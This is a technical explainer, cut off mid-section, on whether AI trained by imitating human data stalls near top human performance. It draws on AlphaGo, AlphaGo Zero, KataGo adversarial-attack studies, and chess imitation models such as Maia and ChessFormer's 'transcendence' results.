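# Do systems trained on human data stall near top human performance?

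## Learning from people and the claim that it has a ceiling

Many AI systems learn skills from people. Researchers collect records of human behaviour, such as the moves of expert Go players or the text of books and web pages, and train a neural network to predict what the person did next. Engineers have used this method, called imitation learning or behavioural cloning, to build game players, self-driving cars, robots and chatbots. Researchers have long suspected that a system trained this way can get no better than the people it copies.

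Two well-known statements of the claim date from 2017, and both come from work on games. OpenAI's blog post *More on Dota 2* describes a program that had just beaten top professionals in one-on-one matches of the online battle game Dota 2. OpenAI wrote that systems that learn from labelled examples "can only be as good as their training datasets", whereas a program that plays against itself produces better data as it improves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made the claim more cautiously in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, which introduced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built to learn without any human games. They wrote that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it, citing *Building Expert Systems*, a 1984 book from a time when engineers wrote specialists' knowledge into programs by hand, as rules.

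Both groups still saw some use for human data. In its post, OpenAI also planned a system for the full five-against-five game and proposed starting with behavioural cloning on 5.8 million games by expert-level players.

The claim has since moved from games to language models. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, grant that copying people is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently, but argue that copying alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks. They expect the best human data to run out soon, and they point out that human writing cannot contain discoveries nobody has made, such as new theorems. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general reason. Without a reward or some other correcting signal, a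 system that copies an expert cannot tell the expert's mistakes from good moves, so perfect imitation reproduces both.

### What a copying system learns

The thing that imitation trains is a policy: a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. Shown a Go position, a policy might give 40% to one corner move, 25% to another and the rest to the remaining legal moves. Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly it predicted what people actually did:

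L = −(1/N) Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the i-th recorded situation, aᵢ is the action the person took in it, p(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy gave that action, and N is the number of examples. An example adds about 0.69 to the sum if the policy gave the human's move a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave the move 1%. A language model trained only in this way, on text, is called a base model.

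Nothing in the formula refers to winning, so a blunder in the records counts as a correct answer, just as a brilliant move does. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a formal treatment, uses "expert" to mean whoever supplied the data, without assuming that this person plays well. The loss is also lowest when the policy matches how often people choose each action. If six players in ten answer a certain opening with move A and four with move B, the policy with the lowest loss chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. A system that chooses moves with those probabilities plays like a randomly chosen member of the group. Always choosing the most likely move instead can avoid mistakes that the players do not share, which is one way that even pure copying might outperform the people copied.

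The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a system on a score for the results of its own actions. The Dota 2 program, for example, received rewards for winning and for interim measures such as its health. In self-play, the system trains against a copy or an earlier version of itself, as AlphaGo Zero did when it began with random moves and played millions of games. Search is the computation a system does while deciding what to do. A chess program searches when it tries out a move, the likely replies and its own answers to those replies before choosing. A verifiable reward is a training score that an automatic check can set, such as a proof checker's test of whether each step of a proof follows.

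These methods resemble imitation more than the contrast suggests. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned by predicting moves, with the same cross-entropy term in its loss. But the moves came from its own search, which usually chose better moves than the network did alone. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which supplied better moves to predict. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games, which only required replacing the search's preferences with the human's move as the target. Prediction therefore does not in itself hold a system at a fixed level. The system's progress depends on whether the moves it learns from get better, which cannot happen with a fixed set of old games.

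### Why copies often fall short of their teachers

A copier can also end up well below its teachers, because small errors add up over a long task. If it departs from what its teacher would have done on 1% of moves, its chance of getting through 100 moves without departing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Each departure can also lead to a position that the teacher never reached and so never showed how to handle, and there the copier's error rate may be much higher than 1%.

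Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. In the form that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give, the bound is

J(copier) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the total cost a player runs up over the task, T is the number of steps and ε is the copier's error rate. The square comes from simple bookkeeping, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out informally. An error on the first step can spoil all T steps, an error on the second can spoil T − 1, and so on down to the last. With a 1% error rate and no way back after a mistake, a copier spends on average about half a move lost in a game of ten moves, and about 37 moves lost in a game of a hundred. The game is ten times longer and the damage about seventy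 times greater.

The bound assumes that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and that the error rate ε is averaged over the situations the expert got into, which are the only ones in the data. It describes the worst case, which some tasks reach but many do not. For example, a driver who drifts a little can steer back. Where such recovery is possible and training covers the situations the copier itself gets into, Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Their method, DAgger, provides that coverage by letting the copier act, asking the expert for the right action in each situation the copier reached, and adding the answers to the training data. This requires an expert who can answer new questions, so an archive of old games is not enough.

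Foster and colleagues later proved that behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss given above can keep the shortfall growing in proportion to T, rather than T squared, from recorded data alone. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the network can represent the expert's policy. When the total reward at stake stays fixed however long the task runs, the shortfall need not grow at all. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies any worse relative to the experts. However, those experts were themselves trained programs. Human players vary their choices, and Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert does this.

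All of these results limit how much *worse* an imitator can be than its teacher, but none limits how much better it can be. Compounding errors are a good reason to expect an imitator to perform worse than the people it copied, but they do not prove that it must.

### Human data that is not imitation

"Human data" covers at least three kinds of data, and the argument for a ceiling applies more strongly to some than to others. One kind is records of what people did, such as game moves, driving logs and written text. Imitation in the strict sense means training on these records.

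Chatbot developers commonly have people compare or score a model's answers, then use reinforcement learning to make well-rated answers more likely. A model trained this way is not copying anyone's answers, and it may come to write better than its raters because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Silver and Sutton expect a ceiling here too, usually an "impenetrable" one, because a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with a move from AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The experts commenting on the game thought the move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to the win. If they had been scoring each of the program's moves, they would have trained it not to play that one.

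When people collect measurements, their own skill at prediction doesn't limit what a system can learn from the data. Laboratory scientists produced the table of known protein structures, for example, but its entries describe molecules. A network trained on it is limited by the accuracy of the instruments and the range of proteins studied, not by how well anyone can guess a protein's shape. Silver and Sutton give a useful example of the difference between a judgement and a measurement. An expert who reads a cake recipe and calls it good is judging in advance, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a result, even though the report comes from a human.

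### What a ceiling could mean

The claim also has several versions of different strength. The mildest is that systems that imitate humans stay below the level of the best humans. One reason to expect this is that their errors compound. Another is that the best players contribute only a small share of the recorded games in most datasets.

A stronger and more popular version of the claim is that systems trained by imitation stop improving at the level of the best humans. This is oddly specific, because nothing in the loss function marks out the strength of a world champion. A system that learned from ordinary players would need some reason to improve beyond them and then stop at that level. Supporting this version would require finding a plateau near the top of the human range, where more imitation of the same kind of data adds little skill.

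The strongest version of the claim is that *any* system that starts from human data stops at human level, whatever training follows. Silver and Sutton do not go this far. They write about imitation "in isolation", and one of their main examples of progress is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning against a proof checker. Kahn reports a view closer to the strongest version among reinforcement learning "purists" such as Silver, who left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing superintelligence. They think AI will have to discard human knowledge and learn from first principles.

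The boldest version of the claim is false as a general law, and AlphaGo Master is a counterexample. Master, a predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, was first trained to predict human moves, then improved through self-play, and beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games. That is superhuman play in the ordinary sense of being better than the best individual human at a stated task under stated conditions. Starting from human games may still leave a system somewhat weaker than it could have been. AlphaGo Zero, which did not start from human games, beat Master 89 games to 11, but Master also relied on hand-made descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain its loss.

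### Ratings and the width of the human range

Researchers usually express differences in playing strength as Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If one player is rated D points above another, the expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half a point. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a gap of 200 gives about 0.76. In the tournament that DeepMind ran among its programs, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858. The gap of 327 predicts a score of 0.87, close to the 0.89 of their match. (The agreement is a little lucky, since the ratings came from games at five seconds a move and the match allowed two hours.) Only gaps carry meaning, and only among players whose results connect them, so a 3,000 in chess and a 3,000 in Go have nothing to do with each other.

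On such a scale the human range is wide, and programs can take decades to cross it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI progress, has estimated how long this took in several games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and better than every human in 2017, more than thirty years later. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a figure of about 21 years for StarCraft, a real-time war game, starting from beginner level in 1998. Its table labels the end point "superhuman", but the text acknowledges that the evidence, a win over one strong professional in 2018, supports only a high professional level.

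Around 2000, Go programs were progressing slowly through the middle of the long range of human skill. They were still far below professionals after years of work, and an observer might well have mistaken this for a ceiling. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the top of the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that the best program overtook the best human rating in 2006, at 2,902 against 2,851, and that the leading program was rated 3,558 by 2020.

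These histories cover whole fields and mix hand-written programs with learned ones, so they cannot show whether imitation itself has a limit. A single project can also cross the same kind of range quickly. In early June 2017, OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat a tester rated above only about 15% of players. By 11 August it had beaten a former world champion 2–0, though visitors to a public event soon found odd tactics that defeated it. Telling a plateau from a slow stretch requires keeping the method fixed, adding more human examples or using a larger network, and seeing whether performance stops improving.

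## Go: predicting expert moves, then self-play

Go comes close to such a test, because DeepMind trained successively larger networks to predict human moves from the same online archive. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board by the end. A player usually has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. Strong amateurs hold dan ranks, which run from 1 to 9 on the KGS Go Server, the site that supplied the archive. Professionals have a separate dan scale that starts at a higher level.

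### How well the copies played

The earliest move predictors played poorly and lost to GNU Go, a traditional program of modest amateur strength, according to *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014). Clark and Storkey's deeper networks predicted 41.1% of expert moves in one collection of games and 44.4% in another, and consistently beat GNU Go. Clark and Storkey left previous moves out of the network's input, partly because experts made all the previous moves in the training data, while in a real game the network or its opponent may have made much worse ones.

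*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) describes a 12-layer network trained on about 27 million KGS positions. It predicted 55% of the moves in games outside its training data. It beat GNU Go in 97% of games by playing its most probable move each time, with no search. Size mattered greatly, as a small three-layer version predicted 37.5% of moves and won only 3.4% of its games.

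Huang, a 6-dan amateur, took the same prediction test and got about 52% right, so the network predicted expert moves as well as a 6-dan human. But it played worse than one, winning only 11% of its games against Pachi, a search program ranked 2 dan. Prediction accuracy weights every move equally, even though a single overlooked capture can decide a game.

The KGS archive held more games by weaker dan players than by stronger ones, so plain imitation would mostly have copied the weaker players. Maddison and colleagues therefore added the player's rank to the network's input. The same network won 49% of games against a fixed opponent when the rank was set to 1 dan, and 68% when it was set to 9 dan.

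AlphaGo also began by learning to predict expert moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), which introduced the program, Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 KGS games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan. Its accuracy reached 57.0%. In a tournament among programs, the network earned an Elo rating of 1,517 without search, compared with 1,298 for Pachi, a 2-dan program, and 1,888 and 1,929 for the 6-dan programs Zen and Crazy Stone. An amateur rank corresponds to about 230 points, so the network played at roughly 3 dan, well below the weakest players it had copied. Fan Hui, the European champion and a low-ranked professional, had a rating of 2,908. Taken literally, these ratings imply that the network would win about one game in three thousand against him.

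A similar network at Facebook reached about the same level. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes the program, darkforest. Its network held a stable 3 dan on KGS without search (*FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go*, 2017). With search, darkforest reached 5 dan.

These networks stopped far below the best human players, but they were still improving when DeepMind turned most of its effort to other methods. When Silver and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer of AlphaGo's network from 128 to 256, its accuracy at predicting expert moves rose only from 54.6% to 55.9%, but the share of games it won against a reference network rose from 36% to 67%. A deeper DeepMind network later reached 60.4% accuracy.

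Playing strength also depends on how a program chooses a move from the probabilities it predicts. Hsueh and Ikeda studied HumanSL, a more recent network that imitates human players and works with the free Go program KataGo. They found that a compromise between always playing the most probable move and sampling in proportion to the probabilities worked better than either method for reaching an intended strength. HumanSL can also imitate professionals from a chosen year, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page.

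### What AlphaGo added to imitation

AlphaGo's developers next used reinforcement learning. They made a copy of the human-trained network and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. If it won, training made all the moves it had played a little more probable, and if it lost, a little less. For each move, the change to the network's weights ρ was

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

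where s is the position, a is the move, and z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without z, this would be the update for imitating the network's own moves. The result of the game decides whether training pushes towards a move or away from it.

After a day of self-play training and well over a million games, the new network beat the human-trained one in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, still without search. Silver and colleagues compare this with the 11% that Maddison's network won, but self-play did not produce the whole gain. AlphaGo's human-trained network won 55% of its tournament games against Pachi, even though Pachi was running more simulations per move than in the 85% test.

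The developers then trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on human games from KGS, the network memorised their results, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The 160,000 games provided too few results to learn from, because all the positions in a game share the same result. When the team instead trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different game generated by the self-play network, the error on new positions fell to 0.234.

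### How tree search improves a policy

AlphaGo combined its networks by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It does so through many simulations, each with three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until they lead to a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Add that position, estimate who is winning there, and use the policy network to give its legal moves starting probabilities.
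3. Go back up the path and update the average value of each move along it.

At the end, the program plays the move it has visited most often. In step 1, the most promising move is the one with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average value so far and U is a bonus for moves that the search has explored little:

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the policy network's probability, N is the number of visits, the sum runs over all moves b in the position, and c sets how much to explore. The bonus is larger for moves with higher P but shrinks as visits accumulate, so after many simulations the choice of move depends mostly on the values.

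A small example shows how search can overrule the policy that guides it. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, with c = 1. Suppose also that positions after A always receive a value of −0.2 and positions after B +0.4, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Both moves score zero at the start, and the tie goes to A as the likelier move. On the second simulation, A scores −0.2 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.15 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30, so the search tries B. After ten simulations it has visited A twice and B eight times. The policy preferred A by 70 to 30, and the search prefers B by 80 to 20. (In a real search the values change as the tree grows deeper.)

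AlphaGo judged who was winning by averaging two estimates, one from the value network and one from a rollout, a rapid playout to the end of the game using a simpler policy fitted to human moves. Silver and colleagues found that the human-trained network gave the search better starting probabilities for moves than the self-play network, even though the self-play network had beaten it in direct play. They suggest that people choose a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search benefits from a good list of candidates, which it then evaluates to find the best. The value network, however, worked better when trained on self-play games than on games played by the human-trained network.

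In the tournament, adding search with rollouts to the human-trained network raised its rating from 1,517 to 2,416, about two amateur ranks above the 6-dan programs. This version's policies had learned only from human games, so the gain came from search. Adding the value network raised the rating to 2,890, and spreading the search over many machines raised it to 3,140. The distributed version beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap.

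### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

In AlphaGo, search improved the moves played in a game, but the policy network that guided it stayed as it was. AlphaGo Zero used the improved moves as training data. It had one network with two outputs, move probabilities p and an estimate v of who would win. Training repeated three steps:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. The program stores each position with the search's preferences π, which come from the visit counts, and the eventual winner z.
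2. The network trains on positions from the latest 500,000 games.
3. At regular intervals, the newly trained network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

The training step minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + λ‖θ‖²

The first term measures how badly the network predicted the winner. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss, with the search's move probabilities π as the target. The last term is a small penalty on large weights θ, which discourages memorising. In the example above, π is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The middle term starts at about 1.03, when the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, and falls to 0.50 if the network's probabilities match the search's.

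Such a loop could in principle reinforce its own mistakes, but the rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game, and random noise in the search makes the program try moves to which the network assigns a low probability. Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly in the first run, which lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016. At the end of the run, it beat that version 100–0.

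### The same network with two teachers

Silver and colleagues tested what self-play contributed by comparing AlphaGo Zero's network with one of the same design, trained on human games from the KGS archive. Both used the same kind of search and had 0.4 seconds a move. On a separate set of professional games, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of moves, against 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. The human-trained network was also the stronger player at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

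The self-play network was less accurate than the human-trained network at predicting professionals' moves, but more accurate at predicting who won their games. Its mean squared error in predicting the winners was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, although it had never trained on a human game.

The paper plots the human-trained player's rating but doesn't give the number. The rating was probably below AlphaGo Lee's 3,739, because self-play overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours but overtook AlphaGo Lee only after 36.

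The comparison controls well for network design and search, but not for the amount of data. The human-trained network learned from a fixed archive, which Silver and colleagues label as amateur games, while the self-play network had millions of new games and the computation used to search every move. The result therefore shows that self-play can get much stronger play from the same network, but not how far imitation would have gone with millions of professional games.

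### Ratings, and the case of Master

DeepMind then trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and entered it in a tournament with its predecessors. The table combines ratings from this tournament and the original AlphaGo tournament. Silver and colleagues tied the later scale to the earlier ratings, so the two sets are roughly comparable.

| Player | Source of its training data | Search | Elo rating |
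|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's human-trained network | Human games | No | 1,517 |
| The same network with rollouts | Human games | Yes | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network | Self-play | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | Yes | 5,185 |

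The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports ratings of 3,661 for Ke Jie, then the world's top player, and 3,526 for Lee Sedol. Human and program ratings come from mostly separate pools of games, but Master and Zero are rated so far above both players that this matters little.

AlphaGo Zero's network without search has a higher rating than Fan Hui. Choosing moves at a glance therefore cannot by itself explain why the human-trained networks stayed at amateur level. A network can play at professional level without looking ahead if it has learned from good enough moves. (Zero's network was also much larger than AlphaGo's, which accounts for some of the difference.)

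In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credited its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is hard to accept as a full explanation, because Master started on human games and still had a 60–0 record. Human games helped start this line of programs, but self-play carried it further, and by 2017 the human games were a distant influence. Andy Okun, reporting from Ke Jie's match that May, heard Silver explain that the version playing Ke Jie had trained entirely on games played by earlier AlphaGo versions. Those games were by then the best data available.

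Network design also accounts for much of the progress after AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. Using a residual network, whose layers have shortcuts between them, added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. Master and Zero had both improvements, which AlphaGo Lee lacked, so the new design could explain the entire 1,119-point difference between Lee and Master.

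Through self-play, without human games, Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then shifted toward variations nobody had known. But it learned ladders late in training. These are long chains of forced captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports the same weakness in a reimplementation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's later version of the method for Go, chess and shogi. That program learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. Doubling its search still added about 200 Elo points at the end of training, so even a network this strong missed things that a longer search could find.

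### What superhuman strength left uncovered

Some gaps were much worse than ladders. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which learned by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. Each program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies.

When KataGo played without search, their first attacker beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early and lose on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, a second attacker found a deeper flaw. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

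This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million simulations, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and used it, without computer help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS more than 90% of the time. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, with which a professional would almost never lose.

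Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so no set of Elo ratings can describe these results. KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who play normal Go, and its rating is accurate for them. Through self-play, it learned to handle the moves that copies of itself were likely to make, and those copies rarely tried to capture a ring of stones. As far as Wang and colleagues know, people had not found the flaw either, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

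KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. The attacker's success rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against one of the retrained versions. But after further training, the attacker learned a variation that won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 simulations.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence at a later stage, along with two others. By May 2024 KataGo had trained on many more ring positions, but a new attacker still won 56% of games when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations a move. Another attacker, using an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations a move, where KataGo is still superhuman.

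For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat every earlier attacker, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. An attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 simulations. Longer search cut that attacker's win rate to 4% at 4,096 simulations.

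The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached top human level with enough search and won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause of the weakness. They suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only an equal that reasons the same way may have little incentive to explore, and may settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure.

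## Chess: models trained only on human games

Chess programs passed the best humans without imitating them. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched possible lines of play and scored the resulting positions with a formula its engineers wrote by hand. AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, replaced the formula with a neural network that learned entirely by self-play. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports that AlphaZero surpassed the strongest engines that used handwritten formulas. Stockfish, the best known of those engines, later switched to a neural network too.

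Researchers have since trained chess networks on human games alone, mostly to study how people play or how imitation works. They weren't trying to win championships, so they had little reason to add search or self-play, and their results are a fairly clean test of what imitation can do.

### Maia and the players it copies

Maia is a set of neural networks meant to play chess like ordinary people. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, started from AlphaZero's design but replaced the self-play games with human games from Lichess, a chess site where the average player is rated about 1500. The nine Maia networks each target a different player level, from 1100 to 1900. According to Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, each network was trained on about 12 million games between players of the same level.

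A Maia network receives the position and the last six moves by each side, and picks a move without looking ahead. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that adding tree search made the network worse at predicting people. The lowest accuracy of any Maia network was 46%, when the one trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. This matched the best result of any version of Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart to AlphaZero, at any human level tested. Each network's accuracy fell smoothly as the gap widened between the ratings of the players it was tested on and those it was trained on, so each had learned the habits of its own level and not just sensible chess. A successor, Maia-2 (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), covers all levels with a single model trained on 169 million games.

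The Maia model trained on the lowest-rated players plays much better than they do. Those players were rated 1100 to 1200, but Klein reports that the model has a Lichess rating of 1487 in fast games. If a typical player in that group is rated 1150, Maia would be expected to score about 87% of the points against them. In contrast, the Go networks played well below the level of the players they copied, as did models that copied human players in the negotiation game Diplomacy.

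### Capping the teachers' rating

Maia's surprising rating inspired a more controlled experiment. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several networks, called ChessFormers, on games drawn from a collection of about a billion played on Lichess from January to October 2023. Each network learned only from games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

A ChessFormer is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 50 million adjustable parameters. It takes a game as text and predicts the next character. It gets no board or list of rules, and its training data included no ratings or rewards, although each game's record ended with the result. A ChessFormer can produce illegal moves, and in the tests it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts.

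Each network played 300 test games, 100 against each of three strength settings of Stockfish. To tie the results to a human scale, the researchers first had those settings play several hundred games on Lichess against three of the Maia bots, which gave Stockfish ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of about 50 points. (Lichess uses Glicko-2 ratings, which resemble Elo ratings but also record how uncertain each one is.)

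The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only when they nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability. A 1500-rated player should score about 95% against one rated 1000 and 76% against one rated 1300, so both networks were clearly stronger than even the best players in their training data. The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 played only at about the level of those players.

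This refutes the claim that a model can never beat the people it copies. It provides little evidence about the top of the human range, because 1500 is an average rating on Lichess and neither Maia nor ChessFormer learned from masters.

### Why an exact copy cannot win

Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" for a model outperforming every person whose data it was trained to imitate. In their formal version, there are k experts, and fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i plays move y in position x. Each training example comes from an expert drawn at random, with equal chances. A model that fits such data perfectly learns the average of the experts:

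f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

A reward r(x, y) says how good each move is in each position, and R(f) is the average reward that a player f earns over a set of test positions. A model f̂ transcends its experts if

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

Exact copying cannot achieve this. The copy plays like a randomly chosen expert on every move, so its expected reward is the average of theirs:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

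More data or a larger network would not help, since the proof already assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent anything.

The proof depends on every expert being equally likely to supply the move in every position. If endgame specialists supplied most of the endgame examples and opening specialists most of the opening examples, the average would be weighted towards the players who knew each position best, and a model that only imitated that average might outplay all of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it for later work.

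The proof also concerns single decisions, whereas a game involves many. Suppose winning takes two good moves in a row. One player always finds the first and never the second, and another never finds the first but would always find the second, so neither ever wins. A model trained to imitate both players' choices in both positions would find each move half the time and win a quarter of its games. Real game records would rarely include the second player's choices in the second position, though, because that player never reaches it.

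### Why choosing the favourite can win

A model can get past the limit by changing how it picks from its probabilities. For example, suppose two players face positions with five legal moves. One always finds the best move in openings and chooses at random in endgames, and the other does the opposite. In any position, one player finds the best move and the other has a 20% chance of finding it, so on average they choose it 60% of the time and each of the other four moves 10% of the time. If openings and endgames are equally common, each player finds the best move in 60% of positions, and so does a model that plays each move as often as the pair does. A model that always plays the pair's most common move finds the best move every time.

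*Transcendence*, a blog post by Zhang and Malach (2024) with the same title as the paper, compares this to a beginner playing in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players. Everyone shouts a move, and the beginner plays whichever is loudest. Each audience member sometimes blunders, but rarely when most of the others do.

The right move can be the most common choice without being chosen a majority of the time. If two players each find the right move only 40% of the time, and otherwise each repeats a mistake the other doesn't make, their average gives the right move 40% and each mistake 30%. Choosing the most common move is then always right, although both players are usually wrong. This can also work with a single player, because someone who plays the best move most of the time and a random move otherwise still plays the best move more often than any other.

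Voting makes play worse when many people share a mistake. Suppose 45% of players choose the same wrong move, 30% choose the right one, and the rest choose various other wrong moves. A model that samples from these probabilities finds the right move 30% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move never finds it.

Low-temperature sampling covers the ground between these two ways of choosing. In its standard form, it raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, then rescales them to add up to one:

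p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(z)^(1/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone, and lower temperatures favour the likelier moves more and more. In the two examples, the chance of playing the best move changes like this:

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula printed in the paper instead takes the exponential of each probability divided by the temperature, τ. At a temperature of 1, this would turn the 60% in the first example into 29%. Zhang and colleagues describe a temperature of 1 as giving the model's original distribution, so their experiments presumably used the standard formula. The theorems hold either way, because under both formulas the probability of the most likely move approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero.

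Under those theorems, a model can transcend its experts at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when always choosing the experts' most common move beats the best expert. Whether it does depends on the experts' mistakes. Voting can remove a blunder that most players would have avoided, but it cannot produce a good move that few of them see. Zhang and colleagues write of their own results that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A later taxonomy of transcendence lists error removal as one of several ways to outperform the people in the data.

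### Fewer blunders and less variety

To see where the extra strength came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to analyse 100 games that the ChessFormer capped at 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. For each move played, they sampled 100 moves from the same network at a temperature of 1 and compared the estimated chances of winning.

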